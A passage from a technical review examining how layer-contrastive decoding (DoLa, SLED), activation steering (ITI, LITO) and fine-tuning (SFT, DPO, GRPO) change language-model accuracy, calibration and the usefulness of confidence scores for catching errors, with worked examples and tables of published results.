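DoLa keeps the top answer to both questions, so accuracy doesn't change. But confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.61 on the first question and rises from 0.60 to 0.86 on the second. Suppose the final-layer probabilities were calibrated and a test had 100 questions of each type. The model would make 10 errors on the first type and 40 on the second. A person who checked the 100 answers with the lowest confidence would catch 40 errors without DoLa and 10 with it. AUROC would fall from 0.70 to 0.30, which is worse than random.

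The cut-off loses information in a different way. If the top token has more than 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the final layer's probability, no other token can have a tenth as much, so the cut-off removes them all. Softmax then gives the top token exactly 100%, whether it started at 92% or 99.9%. Confidence also jumps at the threshold. If the final layer gave the answer to question 1 a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.90, its rival would be removed and DoLa's confidence would rise from 61% to 100%.

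DoLa has little effect, good or bad, when the early layer gives every token the same probability. It then divides all the final layer's probabilities by the same number, so the tokens it keeps have the same relative probabilities as before. Greedy decoding therefore picks the same token, with slightly higher confidence because DoLa redistributes the probability of the removed tokens among the rest.

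The original signal is still available, because DoLa has to compute the final layer's probabilities anyway, and a system could report those for whatever token it writes. They would be 90% and 60% for the two questions in the table, and 40% for Olympia, a sign that the model had nearly said something else. A probe could also still work, since DoLa doesn't alter the activations that a given text produces. Sampling agreement would be distorted too if the samples were drawn from DoLa's probabilities.

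### Whether accuracy rises

Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of the first-generation LLaMA model. On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. Accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions, rose by 1 to 4 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three larger models gained 1 to 3 points and the smallest lost a little.

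Part of the TruthfulQA gain came from answering more often. The test counts "I have no comment" as true but uninformative. The 33-billion-parameter model gave that reply to 38% of questions with ordinary decoding and to 8% with DoLa. True and informative answers rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, but false answers also rose, from 37.5% to 43.6%. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model declined to comment with ordinary decoding but claimed with DoLa that they make it harder to hide. In the other three sizes false answers became less common, so DoLa did more than suppress refusals. But for the 33B model it removed a visible error signal, since readers who see "I have no comment" know not to rely on the model.

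The multiple-choice gains looked even larger, but some of them came from a scoring mistake. One TruthfulQA score, MC1, is the share of questions on which the right option gets the highest probability. Another, MC2, is the share of probability that falls on true options. On LLaMA-13B, MC1 rose only from 28.3% to 28.9%, while MC2 rose from 43.3% to 64.9%. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) point out that Chuang and colleagues computed these scores from the log-ratios without the final softmax. Log-ratios aren't log-probabilities, and adding them up over an answer can favour or penalize it for its length. With the softmax restored, LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose from 41% to 52%, compared with 64% in the original paper, and its MC1 still rose from 26% to 32%.

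Da Silva and colleagues then tried DoLa on nine other models. They searched over layer ranges and cut-offs and reported the best setting for each model, which should favor the method. Only Pythia 6.9B improved clearly on TruthfulQA, and it got worse on FACTOR, a test of choosing the true continuation of a news story. The other eight models' FACTOR scores changed by at most a point. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 didn't change at either of the sizes tested, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39% on MC1. When the team traced probabilities through the layers, those of the right and wrong answers tended to start rising at the same layer. When this happens, an early layer provides no contrast between the two answers.

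Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, found a related problem in Llama 3.1 8B. On 1,000 trivia prompts, the entropy of the final layer's predictions averaged 1.37, while that of the early layer DoLa contrasted with averaged 11.75. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, which gives a maximum of 11.76 for this model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The early layer's predictions were therefore nearly uniform, so DoLa was dividing by nearly a constant. Accordingly, DoLa only raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 67.0% to 67.3%. Accuracy rose by one point on GSM8K and fell by two on StrategyQA.

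Results on open-ended TruthfulQA did change a lot in Yu and colleagues' tests. DoLa made answers more informative and less truthful on all three Llama models they tried, as it had for LLaMA-33B. For the 8B model, the share of informative answers rose from 42% to 66% and the share of false ones from 11% to 21%. If the early layers' predictions were as flat on these questions as on trivia, the contrast between layers is very unlikely to have caused these changes. The repetition penalty in their implementation may have caused them.

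Yu and colleagues' own method gets its weaker predictions by skipping a few middle layers, which keeps those predictions fairly sensible. On average, 15.5 of the weaker predictions' top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25, against 0.4 for DoLa's early layer. GSM8K accuracy rose by about four points on the 8B model, but TriviaQA accuracy rose by only half a point. Yu and colleagues did not test confidence. Like DoLa, their method divides the final probabilities by the weaker ones, and the reversal in the table above occurs only when the early layer clearly favors some tokens over others. Contrasting with more sensible predictions could therefore well distort confidence more than DoLa does.

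### What happens to the ranking of answers

Hashimoto and colleagues tested nine decoding methods, including greedy decoding, contrastive decoding with a small second model, DoLa and SLED. The tasks were TriviaQA, one-sentence news summaries, German-to-English translation and the HumanEval programming problems. They measured how well the probability of the whole output and the average entropy over its tokens each ranked the outputs by quality.

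For Llama 3 8B after RLHF, average PRR (multiplied by 100, as in all their results) fell from 23.6 with greedy decoding to 19.7 with DoLa when sequence probability was the confidence, and from 22.4 to 18.0 with token entropy. About a third of each drop comes from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems and so gives very noisy PRRs. TriviaQA and translation have thousands of items each. The table gives PRR on these two tasks with greedy decoding and then with DoLa, using BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) as the quality of a translation:

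| Model | TriviaQA, sequence probability | TriviaQA, token entropy | Translation, sequence probability | Translation, token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.0 → 61.2 | 49.1 → 49.2 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 31.2 → 25.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.1 → 55.6 | 39.4 → 30.9 | 32.9 → 44.0 | 45.9 → 32.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, RLHF | 20.8 → 20.1 | 20.3 → 18.4 | 59.6 → 50.3 | 59.7 → 52.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 64.9 → 63.9 | 53.8 → 52.0 | 65.5 → 65.2 | 64.8 → 60.0 |
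| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.6 → 64.6 | 60.9 → 58.3 | 35.3 → 34.6 | 43.6 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.4 → 65.0 | 66.8 → 58.9 | 41.4 → 40.0 | 47.3 → 41.1 |

Token entropy became a worse predictor of translation quality in all six models. Sequence probability became slightly worse on TriviaQA in all six, by about 6 points in Qwen2.5 14B and 3 or less in the others. On translation, sequence probability improved in some models and worsened in others. For Llama 2 13B, it improved by 11 points while token entropy lost 13, so the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about that model. Averages can also hide losses. Qwen2.5 14B's mean PRR for sequence probability hardly changed because a gain on the noisy HumanEval problems offset the loss on TriviaQA.

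DoLa nearly always made the models more confident. Hashimoto and colleagues report average token entropy for three models, and it rose only on Llama 2 7B's summaries. For Llama 3, it fell by about half on every task. But higher confidence didn't always make the models worse at ranking their outputs by reliability. Zephyr's entropy fell by a third or more, yet the PRR of its sequence probability changed by less than three points on every task. Its probabilities would need recalibrating, but someone using them to find errors would still catch about as many.

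The losses came with better answers on only some tasks. With DoLa, Llama 3's TriviaQA score hardly changed, and it solved 55 of the 164 programming problems instead of 65. Its five quality scores for translation and summaries all rose. The paper appears to list these scores in the wrong columns, since they include a BLEU of 83, far above what such models achieve, but they rise in any order. In what is probably the correct order, BLEU rose from 31.2 to 35.0, while the PRR of sequence probability for the same translations fell from 59.6 to 50.3.

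This result comes closest of any on DoLa to showing better output with a weaker error signal. It isn't conclusive, because PRR also falls when an intervention corrects the errors that were easiest to spot, as it did for model C in the earlier example. The average quality of the most confident 70% of translations before and after would help settle this, but Hashimoto and colleagues don't report it.

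They suggest that emphasizing factual tokens distorts the probabilities. Repetition may also contribute, since models tend to be overconfident when they repeat themselves. DoLa made Llama 3's translations more repetitive but not Zephyr's, which fits the difference in their PRRs. Llama 2 7B is a partial counterexample, because its translations also became more repetitive but its sequence probability ranked them just as well as before.

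Contrastive search had the best average ranking for Llama 3 and Zephyr. Despite its name, it is unrelated to contrastive decoding. It picks tokens that are both probable and unlike the preceding text, but doesn't change the model's probabilities. Contrastive decoding with a small second model had inconsistent effects. On Llama 2 7B, it raised PRR for translation from 38.7 to 49.3 but lowered it on TriviaQA from 63.0 to 16.0, and output quality fell on both tasks.

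SLED's sequence scores were unusable. On TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B, PRR fell from 63.0 to −12.7, so the scores ranked answers worse than chance. The average negative log-probability of an answer was −1,721. A true negative log-probability can't be below zero, so the software was probably adding up raw scores without applying softmax. Token entropy did badly too, with a PRR of 7.8 against 49.1 for greedy decoding. SLED is also hard to set up. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) describes updating SLED's code for newer models, with help from its developers, and tuning it separately for each model. Hashimoto and colleagues' result is a good reason not to use SLED's raw scores as confidence, but weak evidence that the method itself destroys the error signal.

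### Errors that the contrast can't reach

DoLa is poorly suited to correcting high-confidence errors, which are the most harmful kind. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested layer contrast on these errors after finding them at least ten times as common in instruction-trained models as in base models. For each of two models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they took 200 wrong and 200 right answers, all with a length-adjusted probability of at least 95%. They tried 24 configurations and required that at least 97% of the right answers stay right. The best configurations that met this condition corrected only two to four more answers than they spoiled.

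Stronger contrasts corrected more errors but also turned more right answers wrong. Contrasting with a middle layer of Mistral corrected 22 of the 200 errors and turned 16 right answers wrong. One setting for Qwen turned 198 of the 200 right answers wrong.

Huang and colleagues used a simpler formula than DoLa's, subtracting a fraction of one fixed layer's logits from the final logits, without choosing a new layer for each token or applying a plausibility cut-off. The cut-off would have prevented the worst failures, but it would also have excluded most of the right answers. It keeps a token only if its probability is at least a tenth of the top token's, so its logit can be at most 2.3 lower. In the confident errors that Huang and colleagues examined, the right answer's logit was on average 9.8 lower than the top token's in Mistral and 10.4 lower in Qwen. If the wrong token has more than 91%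 of the probability, no other token passes the cut-off, so DoLa can't change the answer and assigns it a probability of 100%.

In a broader comparison, the team applied the same simplified subtraction to four instruction-trained models, along with a control that reran greedy decoding. An error counted as eliminated if the model corrected it, hedged or declined to answer. Layer contrast eliminated 6.2% of Mistral's confident errors, but the control eliminated 3.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 3.4% and 3.2%. On Qwen3 8B the contrast eliminated 5.7%, against 0.5% for the control, but spoiled almost a fifth of the right answers. The paper's headline figure for DoLa, an 8.3% reduction on Llama 3 8B, uses a baseline of zero, so a rerun may account for some of it.

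DoLa can still correct errors where the right answer was a close second, as Olympia was. Those errors already have low enough ordinary token probability to look doubtful, so when DoLa succeeds, it tends to remove errors that a user could have caught. Most of the remaining errors were already hard to catch.

### Using layer differences to detect errors

The differences between layers can also help detect errors. DoLa chooses its contrast layer by measuring the divergence between each layer's predictions and the final layer's. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on these divergences to tell true answers from false ones. On Llama 3 8B, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.87 on TriviaQA and between 0.76 and 0.89 on three other question sets. Perplexity, a form of length-adjusted sequence probability, had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.71 on the same four sets.

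Their own detector, TriLens, did better, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.94. At each layer, it measures the entropy of predictions from three sources: the attention part, which moves information between words; the feed-forward part, which is thought to retrieve stored facts; and the running total of activations. Adding DoLa's divergences changed its average AUROC by less than 0.001, so the entropies already contained nearly all the useful information in the divergences.

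These scores probably overstate how well either detector would work on a model's own answers. Yang and colleagues fed the models prewritten answers, half of them false, and recorded the activations. Detecting a false answer in supplied text may be easier than detecting an error in text the model itself ranks as most likely. They also trained the classifiers on about 8,000 labelled examples of the same kind as the test questions, while perplexity needs no training.

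Huang and colleagues' results on models' own answers are less encouraging. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, they measured how much the top token's lead over the runner-up grew between the middle and late layers. This growth predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.62 for Mistral and 0.59 for Qwen, compared with 0.69 and 0.73 for the entropy of the final layer alone. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they did not train a classifier on all the layers together, so a combined detector might predict errors better.

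## Steering internal activations towards truthful answers

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to a model's activations while it writes. The model's weights stay the same, but every later layer works from altered inputs. DoLa changes the probabilities only after the last layer has produced them, so the model's ordinary probabilities are still available. With activation steering, getting them takes a second run without the vector.

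The best-known method of steering towards truth is inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They developed it after finding that a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true TruthfulQA answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model wrote true answers. If the model has information that its answers don't reflect, pushing its activations towards "true" might make those answers more truthful.

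### How ITI works

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, and the attention part of each layer is made up of 32 units called heads. Li and colleagues gave the model 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, some with true answers and some with false ones, and recorded each head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones, using four-fifths of the pairs, and tested it on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than chance, while the best was 83.3% accurate.

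ITI keeps only the *K* best heads. For each one, it takes the average output on true pairs minus the average on false pairs, which gives a direction θ, and measures the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along that direction. While the model writes, ITI changes the output *x* of each chosen head to

x′ = x + α · σ · θ

and repeats this at every token. The two settings are *K* and the strength α. Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15, which moves each head's output by 15 standard deviations. At higher strengths the model wrote "I have no comment" more often, so its answers became more truthful but less helpful.

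The added term is the same for every question, so a developer can add it permanently to the model's bias terms (constants that each layer already adds). Li and colleagues published a version of Llama 2 edited this way. Anyone who uses only that version never sees the unsteered probabilities.

The original gains from ITI were large. It raised Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a TruthfulQA score that multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Plain LLaMA-7B rose from 30.5% to 43.5% on this score when ITI used only 5% of the questions to find its directions, but its multiple-choice accuracy hardly moved, from 25.7% to 25.9%. Vicuna, another instruction-trained LLaMA, went from 56% to 89% true answers, but judging from the combined scores, its informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

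Li and colleagues also measured how well the steered models predicted ordinary web text. The pre-training penalty rose from 2.16 to 2.48 for LLaMA-7B and from 2.63 to 3.36 for Vicuna, which means the typical probability of the word that came next fell by about a quarter in LLaMA and by half in Vicuna. A base model gets its error signal from being trained to keep this penalty low, so the increase is a warning sign, although it was measured on web text, not on answers to questions.

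### Why one shift can make errors more confident

The steering vector captures how true answers differed from false ones on average in the training pairs, but it contains no information about whether the model's next answer is right.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the later layers pass the shift on unchanged, so that it raises the logit of "No" by 2 relative to "Yes" on every question. Asked whether people use only 10% of their brains, the unsteered model gives "No" a probability of 40%, so it wrongly answers "Yes". Steering raises "No" to 83% and corrects the answer. Asked whether a banana is botanically a berry, the unsteered model wrongly answers "No" with a probability of 60%, and steering raises that to 92%. Accuracy has improved, but the model is now more confident in its remaining error than in the corrected answer.

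*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering real models often has little effect on a particular input, or the opposite of the intended effect, even when the average effect is good. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues also found, in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), that a standard steering vector pushes behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. With ITI, this can turn right answers wrong, a risk that *Steering When Necessary* (2025) attributes to using the same steering strength everywhere.

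Steering also can't supply a fact the model never learned. *HACK* (2025) found that steering affects errors differently depending on whether the model knows the right answer. If the model doesn't know it, steering towards confident, true-sounding text may only make the error more convincing.

Steering also affects probes, but more simply. If a probe reads activations *h* at the place where steering adds a vector *v*, its score changes from w·h + b to w·h + b + w·v. The added term is the same for every question, so the probe's confidence may become far too high, but its ranking of the answers stays the same. Subtracting w·v restores the original scores. This doesn't necessarily hold for probes on later layers, where the model has already processed the shift, or for token probability.

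### Calibration with and without ITI

The most detailed measurements of confidence under ITI come from *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026). The paper compares ITI with its own method, CORAL, which adjusts a model's probabilities using a probe trained on correctness. The comparison covers three chat models of about 7 billion parameters and seven multiple-choice tests. The table gives accuracy and ECE, both in percent, for two of the models, first with ordinary prompting and then with ITI. RACE tests reading comprehension, ARC-Challenge tests school science, and HellaSwag tests the choice of a plausible continuation.

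| Test | Mistral 7B, accuracy | Mistral 7B, ECE | DeepSeek 7B, accuracy | DeepSeek 7B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 61.4 → 61.5 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 55.7 → 55.6 | 4.4 → 16.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9 → 61.9 | 8.6 → 26.0 | 54.2 → 52.7 | 6.2 → 18.8 |
| MMLU | 61.3 → 59.0 | 18.5 → 17.7 | 50.8 → 48.9 | 22.1 → 21.3 |
| HellaSwag | 81.2 → 74.4 | 32.9 → 12.2 | 76.4 → 70.0 | 29.5 → 10.9 |
| Multiple-choice maths | 44.9 → 27.6 | 20.2 → 75.9 | 40.0 → 24.5 | 13.1 → 49.4 |

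On RACE, ITI changed accuracy by at most a tenth of a point but almost quadrupled ECE in both models. It clearly worsened calibration without a meaningful gain in accuracy. ITI did not raise accuracy by more than 0.02 points in any of the 21 combinations of model and test.

ITI may have improved calibration on HellaSwag for the same reason it worsened calibration on RACE. At 81% accuracy, overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above 19%, so Mistral's 33% means it was underconfident on many HellaSwag questions. If ITI raised confidence generally, it would bring confidence closer to accuracy on HellaSwag and push it too high on RACE, where the model started out well calibrated. Falling accuracy would also have narrowed the gap on HellaSwag, by up to 7 of the 21 points. The almost unchanged ECE on MMLU doesn't obviously fit this explanation, and the published results don't include average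 confidence, which would settle the question.

On RACE, Mistral's Brier score improved from 0.197 to 0.178 while its ECE got worse, but 0.178 is lower than Miao and colleagues' Brier formula allows. The formula sums the squared errors over all the options. When a model picks a wrong option, the right one has at most 50%, and the squared errors on those two options add up to at least 0.5. With 38.5% of the answers wrong, the score can't be below 0.193. The Brier score could in principle improve while ECE got worse, because they define ECE by the top option alone, and better probabilities for the lower-ranked options could outweigh a worse one at the top.

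Most likely, they scored only the top option on this test. If so, the three-part formula for the Brier score applies, and because accuracy was the same and calibration was worse, resolution must have risen from about 0.04 to at least 0.07. ITI would then have made Mistral's confidence less well calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, the average negative log-probability of the right option rose from 0.58 to 0.68. That measure penalizes near-certain errors much more heavily than the Brier score does, so a small group of very confident errors could explain the discrepancy.

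These figures are too unreliable to support strong conclusions. On the maths test, Mistral's reported ECE of 75.9% and Brier score of 0.516 can't both be right, because neither version of the Brier score can be lower than the square of the ECE, which here is about 0.58. On OpenBookQA, the ECE is the same to two decimals with and without ITI in all three models, which looks like a copying error. Miao and colleagues' version of ITI also leaves out σ, so it shifts every chosen head by the same amount, however much that head's output normally varies. ITI was also a baseline in their study, so they had less reason to find its best settings.

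One of their side experiments suggests that ITI might be a poor tool for calibration because it changes only a few heads, chosen for how well they separate true statements from false ones. They trained a probe on each of DeepSeek's 960 heads to predict how far the probability of an option was from the truth. No head explained more than 8.5% of the variation, and the best 48 together held only 16% of the total signal.

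More direct evidence is scarce. Miao and colleagues did not report AUROC. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) reports that AUROC stayed at 76.8% on Gemma 3 4B after a uniform shift aimed at confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), however, reports better calibration from steering components chosen for their effect on stated confidence. Neither experiment tested a shift that makes answers more truthful. A convincing test would measure AUROC or selective risk on the same questions before and after ITI, in a model whose accuracy ITI raises.

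### Whether the gains carry over to newer models

Such a model may be hard to find. *REAL* (2025) applied ITI to seven models and measured MC1, the multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA. MC1 rose by 2 to 6 points in three older models, LLaMA-7B and two versions of Llama 2 7B. It fell slightly in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and dropped from 40.2% to 24.5% in the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 7B.

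Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, reimplemented ITI for Llama 3 8B and tested it at four strengths. At the best strength, the model gave answers that were both true and informative on 56 of 100 questions, compared with 58 without steering. That difference is well within the noise, but the study found nothing close to the gains originally reported for ITI. Other forms of steering are no more reliable. Da Silva and colleagues also tested function vectors and task vectors, which steer a model to perform a given task, and many of their models showed no improvement or got worse.

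The truthfulness direction seems to change little during post-training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that it was very similar in base and post-trained versions of the same model, and that a direction learned on one version could steer the other. A more likely problem is that a direction that can be used to detect false statements may not control whether the model makes them.

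In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested steering in Gemma 2 2B with questions about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated the two kinds perfectly. But when the team steered along the difference between the average activations, the method ITI uses, the model declined less often and made up more answers. A direction built from words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", was nearly at right angles to a detection direction built from cautious opening words. Steering worked better after the team turned the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction. The model then declined 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of those about plausible-sounding inventions, and wrongly declined 1.8% of questions about real things.

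The failed steering attempt replaced some refusals with invented answers, even though the invented names could be identified perfectly from the activations beforehand. This removed a visible sign of error, as DoLa did with LLaMA-33B.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models of up to 7 billion parameters along a probe's direction, at six strengths, and corrected none of their wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. They shifted only one layer, at one position just before the answer, which is a much weaker intervention than ITI. Without steering, token probability was a fairly good error signal, with an AUROC of 0.75 for Qwen2.5 7B, but they didn't measure it with steering. Steering that model this way could therefore make a useful signal worse without improving accuracy.

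### Choosing a strength for each question

LITO ("learnable intervention method for truthfulness optimization") lets the strength of the intervention vary from question to question. Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (2024), after finding that the strength at which Llama 2 7B answered correctly differed between questions, and that no strength worked for some of them.

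LITO runs the model with ITI at five strengths, from 5 to 25. For each answer, it averages the last layer's activations over the tokens and records the length-adjusted token probability. A small recurrent network then reads the five sets of activations in order of strength and estimates whether each answer is right. LITO returns the most probable of the answers that the network classifies as right, or "I have no comment" if there are none.

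The system can decline to answer when the steered answers look wrong, which restores a visible sign of error. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues evaluated it with the TA score, the square root of truthfulness times accuracy, which counts an abstention as truthful but not accurate. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 29.2 to 38.8 with this system, compared with 31.7 for ITI at its best single strength.

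A model can raise its TA score by abstaining at random. A model that answers everything and gets 30% right scores 30. If it withholds 30 of 100 answers at random, 21 right answers remain, truthfulness becomes 51%, and the score rises to 32.7. That is the highest score this model can reach through random abstention, so LITO's gain on Natural Questions probably reflects information about which answers are wrong. Smaller gains on tests where accuracy is low are harder to interpret.

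A simpler rule sometimes did nearly as well as LITO. It takes the most probable of the five answers and abstains if that probability is below 60%. With Vicuna 7B, this rule beat LITO slightly on two of the four tests, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that it preserved accuracy where LITO lost some. Token probability after steering was therefore still useful for at least one model. The rule often did badly with the much older GPT-2 models, and on SciQ, a set of science questions, it cut GPT-2 Large's score from 40.0 to 27.8. Both approaches need five model runs per question, and LITO also needs a few thousand marked answers to train its network.

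### Forecasting side effects

Steering can also change how much doubt a model expresses in its text. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) defined 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, concision and disclosing uncertainty. They steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model rate all 67 on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, typically a shift of 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random vectors shifted the ratings by about 0.007.

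The side effects of steering were often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure made it less thorough. Developers sometimes check for side effects by measuring the angle between two steering vectors, but the angle is the same whichever vector is applied, so it can't predict this asymmetry. Angles explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

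Ong and colleagues forecast the side effects of steering using only unsteered text. They fit a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the layer to be steered, and train a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of a steering vector v on a behaviour is r·(Wv). Among the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted their size less well.

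A developer could use such a forecast to learn that a truthfulness vector is likely to suppress hedging, and then test for that before release. But the forecast is a single number for each vector and behaviour, the same for every question, so it can predict that a model will express less doubt overall but not whether the answers the model still hedges on will be the wrong ones.

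## Fine-tuning on preferred or truthful answers

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the original probabilities can be recovered only if the developer kept the old model. Two common methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the answer that raters preferred in each pair. A developer can build training data for both from the same questions, but the two methods train the model towards different probabilities.

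### What each loss rewards

SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, the negative log-probability of the example answer, added up over its tokens:

L_SFT = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the answer's token at position t, and π is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at p = 0.99. The loss therefore pushes the model towards 70%, which is the calibrated probability. Training has this effect only if the example answers are right, the later questions resemble the training questions, and the model hasn't memorized the examples.

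DPO compares the model with π_ref, a frozen copy from before the training. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(βΔ), with Δ = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting, often 0.1. If training has doubled the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one, Δ is log 2. The loss falls as Δ grows, with a slope of −βσ(−βΔ). As Huang and colleagues point out, this slope is never zero at any finite Δ. If raters always prefer the same answer, the model can always reduce its loss by widening the gap.

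When raters disagree, the best gap Δ is finite but can still be large. Suppose 70% of them prefer A to B. The average loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.7, which at β = 0.1 means Δ = 8.5, so DPO training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4,800. A model that started at 50% for each answer would end at 99.98% for A. SFT on the preferred answers would have taken it to 70%, because SFT fits the probability of the answer to the raters' 70%, while DPO fits σ(βΔ) to it.

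DPO can also raise the probability of answers that appear in neither half of a preference pair. Ren and Sutherland call this the "squeezing effect", and Hashimoto and colleagues describe it as probability concentrating on the most likely token. It happens because a training step that pushes down the rejected answer lowers the rejected token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token gains most.

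Suppose the rejected answer is "The capital of Australia is Melbourne" and the preferred one is "Canberra is the capital". After the words "The capital of Australia is", the model gives Sydney 70%, Canberra 25% and Melbourne 5%. One step of size 1 against Melbourne changes these to 81%, 18% and 1%. The model is now more confident in Sydney, which is wrong, even though the raters preferred the right answer. At the first word, both answers have the same preceding text, so the update towards the preferred answer cancels this effect on the other tokens. Later in the answers the preceding text differs, so the two updates no longer have to cancel.

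### One model trained three ways

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained one copy with SFT, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards right answers. Each copy trained for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples.

The team tested the models on seven sets of questions. On four of them the model picks a label, and its confidence is the probability of that label divided by the total for all valid labels. On GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, with and without supporting documents, the model writes an answer, and its confidence is a form of P(True) computed from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The averages over the seven tests were:

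| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

DPO raised accuracy by three points and lowered AUROC by 0.021. Almost all of that drop came from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629 while accuracy rose by 1.3 points. On the other six tests, the average AUROC was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after.

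AUROC can fall harmlessly if an intervention removes the errors that were easiest to spot, but on GSM8K, DPO also increased the errors among the more confident answers. It reduced total errors from 99 to 82 out of 1,319 answers, as calculated from the accuracy Xie and colleagues list for each tenth of the answers, ordered by confidence. Errors fell from 85 to 51 in the less confident half but rose from 14 to 31 in the more confident half. Someone who checked only the less confident half would therefore have missed more than twice as many errors after DPO, even though the new model was more accurate.

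The same lists show a problem that the average AUROC hides. Here is the error rate, in percent, among the most confident fifth of the answers:

| Test | Start | DPO | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| AG News (sorting news stories by topic) | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
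| GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | 7.2 | 10.8 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 3.3 | 10.7 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

After DPO, the most confident answers contained more errors on five of the seven tests. On BoolQ, errors among the 654 most confident answers rose from 4 to 29, although overall accuracy rose from 84.4% to 89.2%. On plain TriviaQA, AUROC improved because DPO ranked answers better in the middle of the range, but the top of the ranking got worse. On most of these tests, the starting model would be better for a system that answers only when it is very sure, but the DPO model would usually be better for one that answers nearly everything. The CommonsenseQA difference is only a few answers, and Xie and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but the BoolQ change is too large to plausibly be sampling noise.

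DPO's lower ECE is consistent with this, because the improvement on BoolQ from 0.149 to 0.105 came entirely from higher accuracy. Average confidence was 99.4% before DPO and 99.7% after. In both models, all but the least confident tenth of the BoolQ answers had an average confidence that rounds to 100.0%. The starting model's confidence ranking was still informative, since accuracy rose steadily from the least confident tenth to the most confident. DPO may have pushed many probabilities so close to 1 that tiny numerical differences decided their order.

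The design of the training pairs may also matter. For GSM8K and TriviaQA questions, the rejected answer was an empty string, so the model learned from these pairs to prefer any answer over none, not right answers over wrong ones. This flaw can't fully explain the GSM8K result, because the TriviaQA pairs shared it and AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.829 to 0.851.

Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but for GRPO this is true only relative to SFT. Compared with the starting model, GRPO left the average AUROC about the same and improved ECE, though again mainly because accuracy rose.

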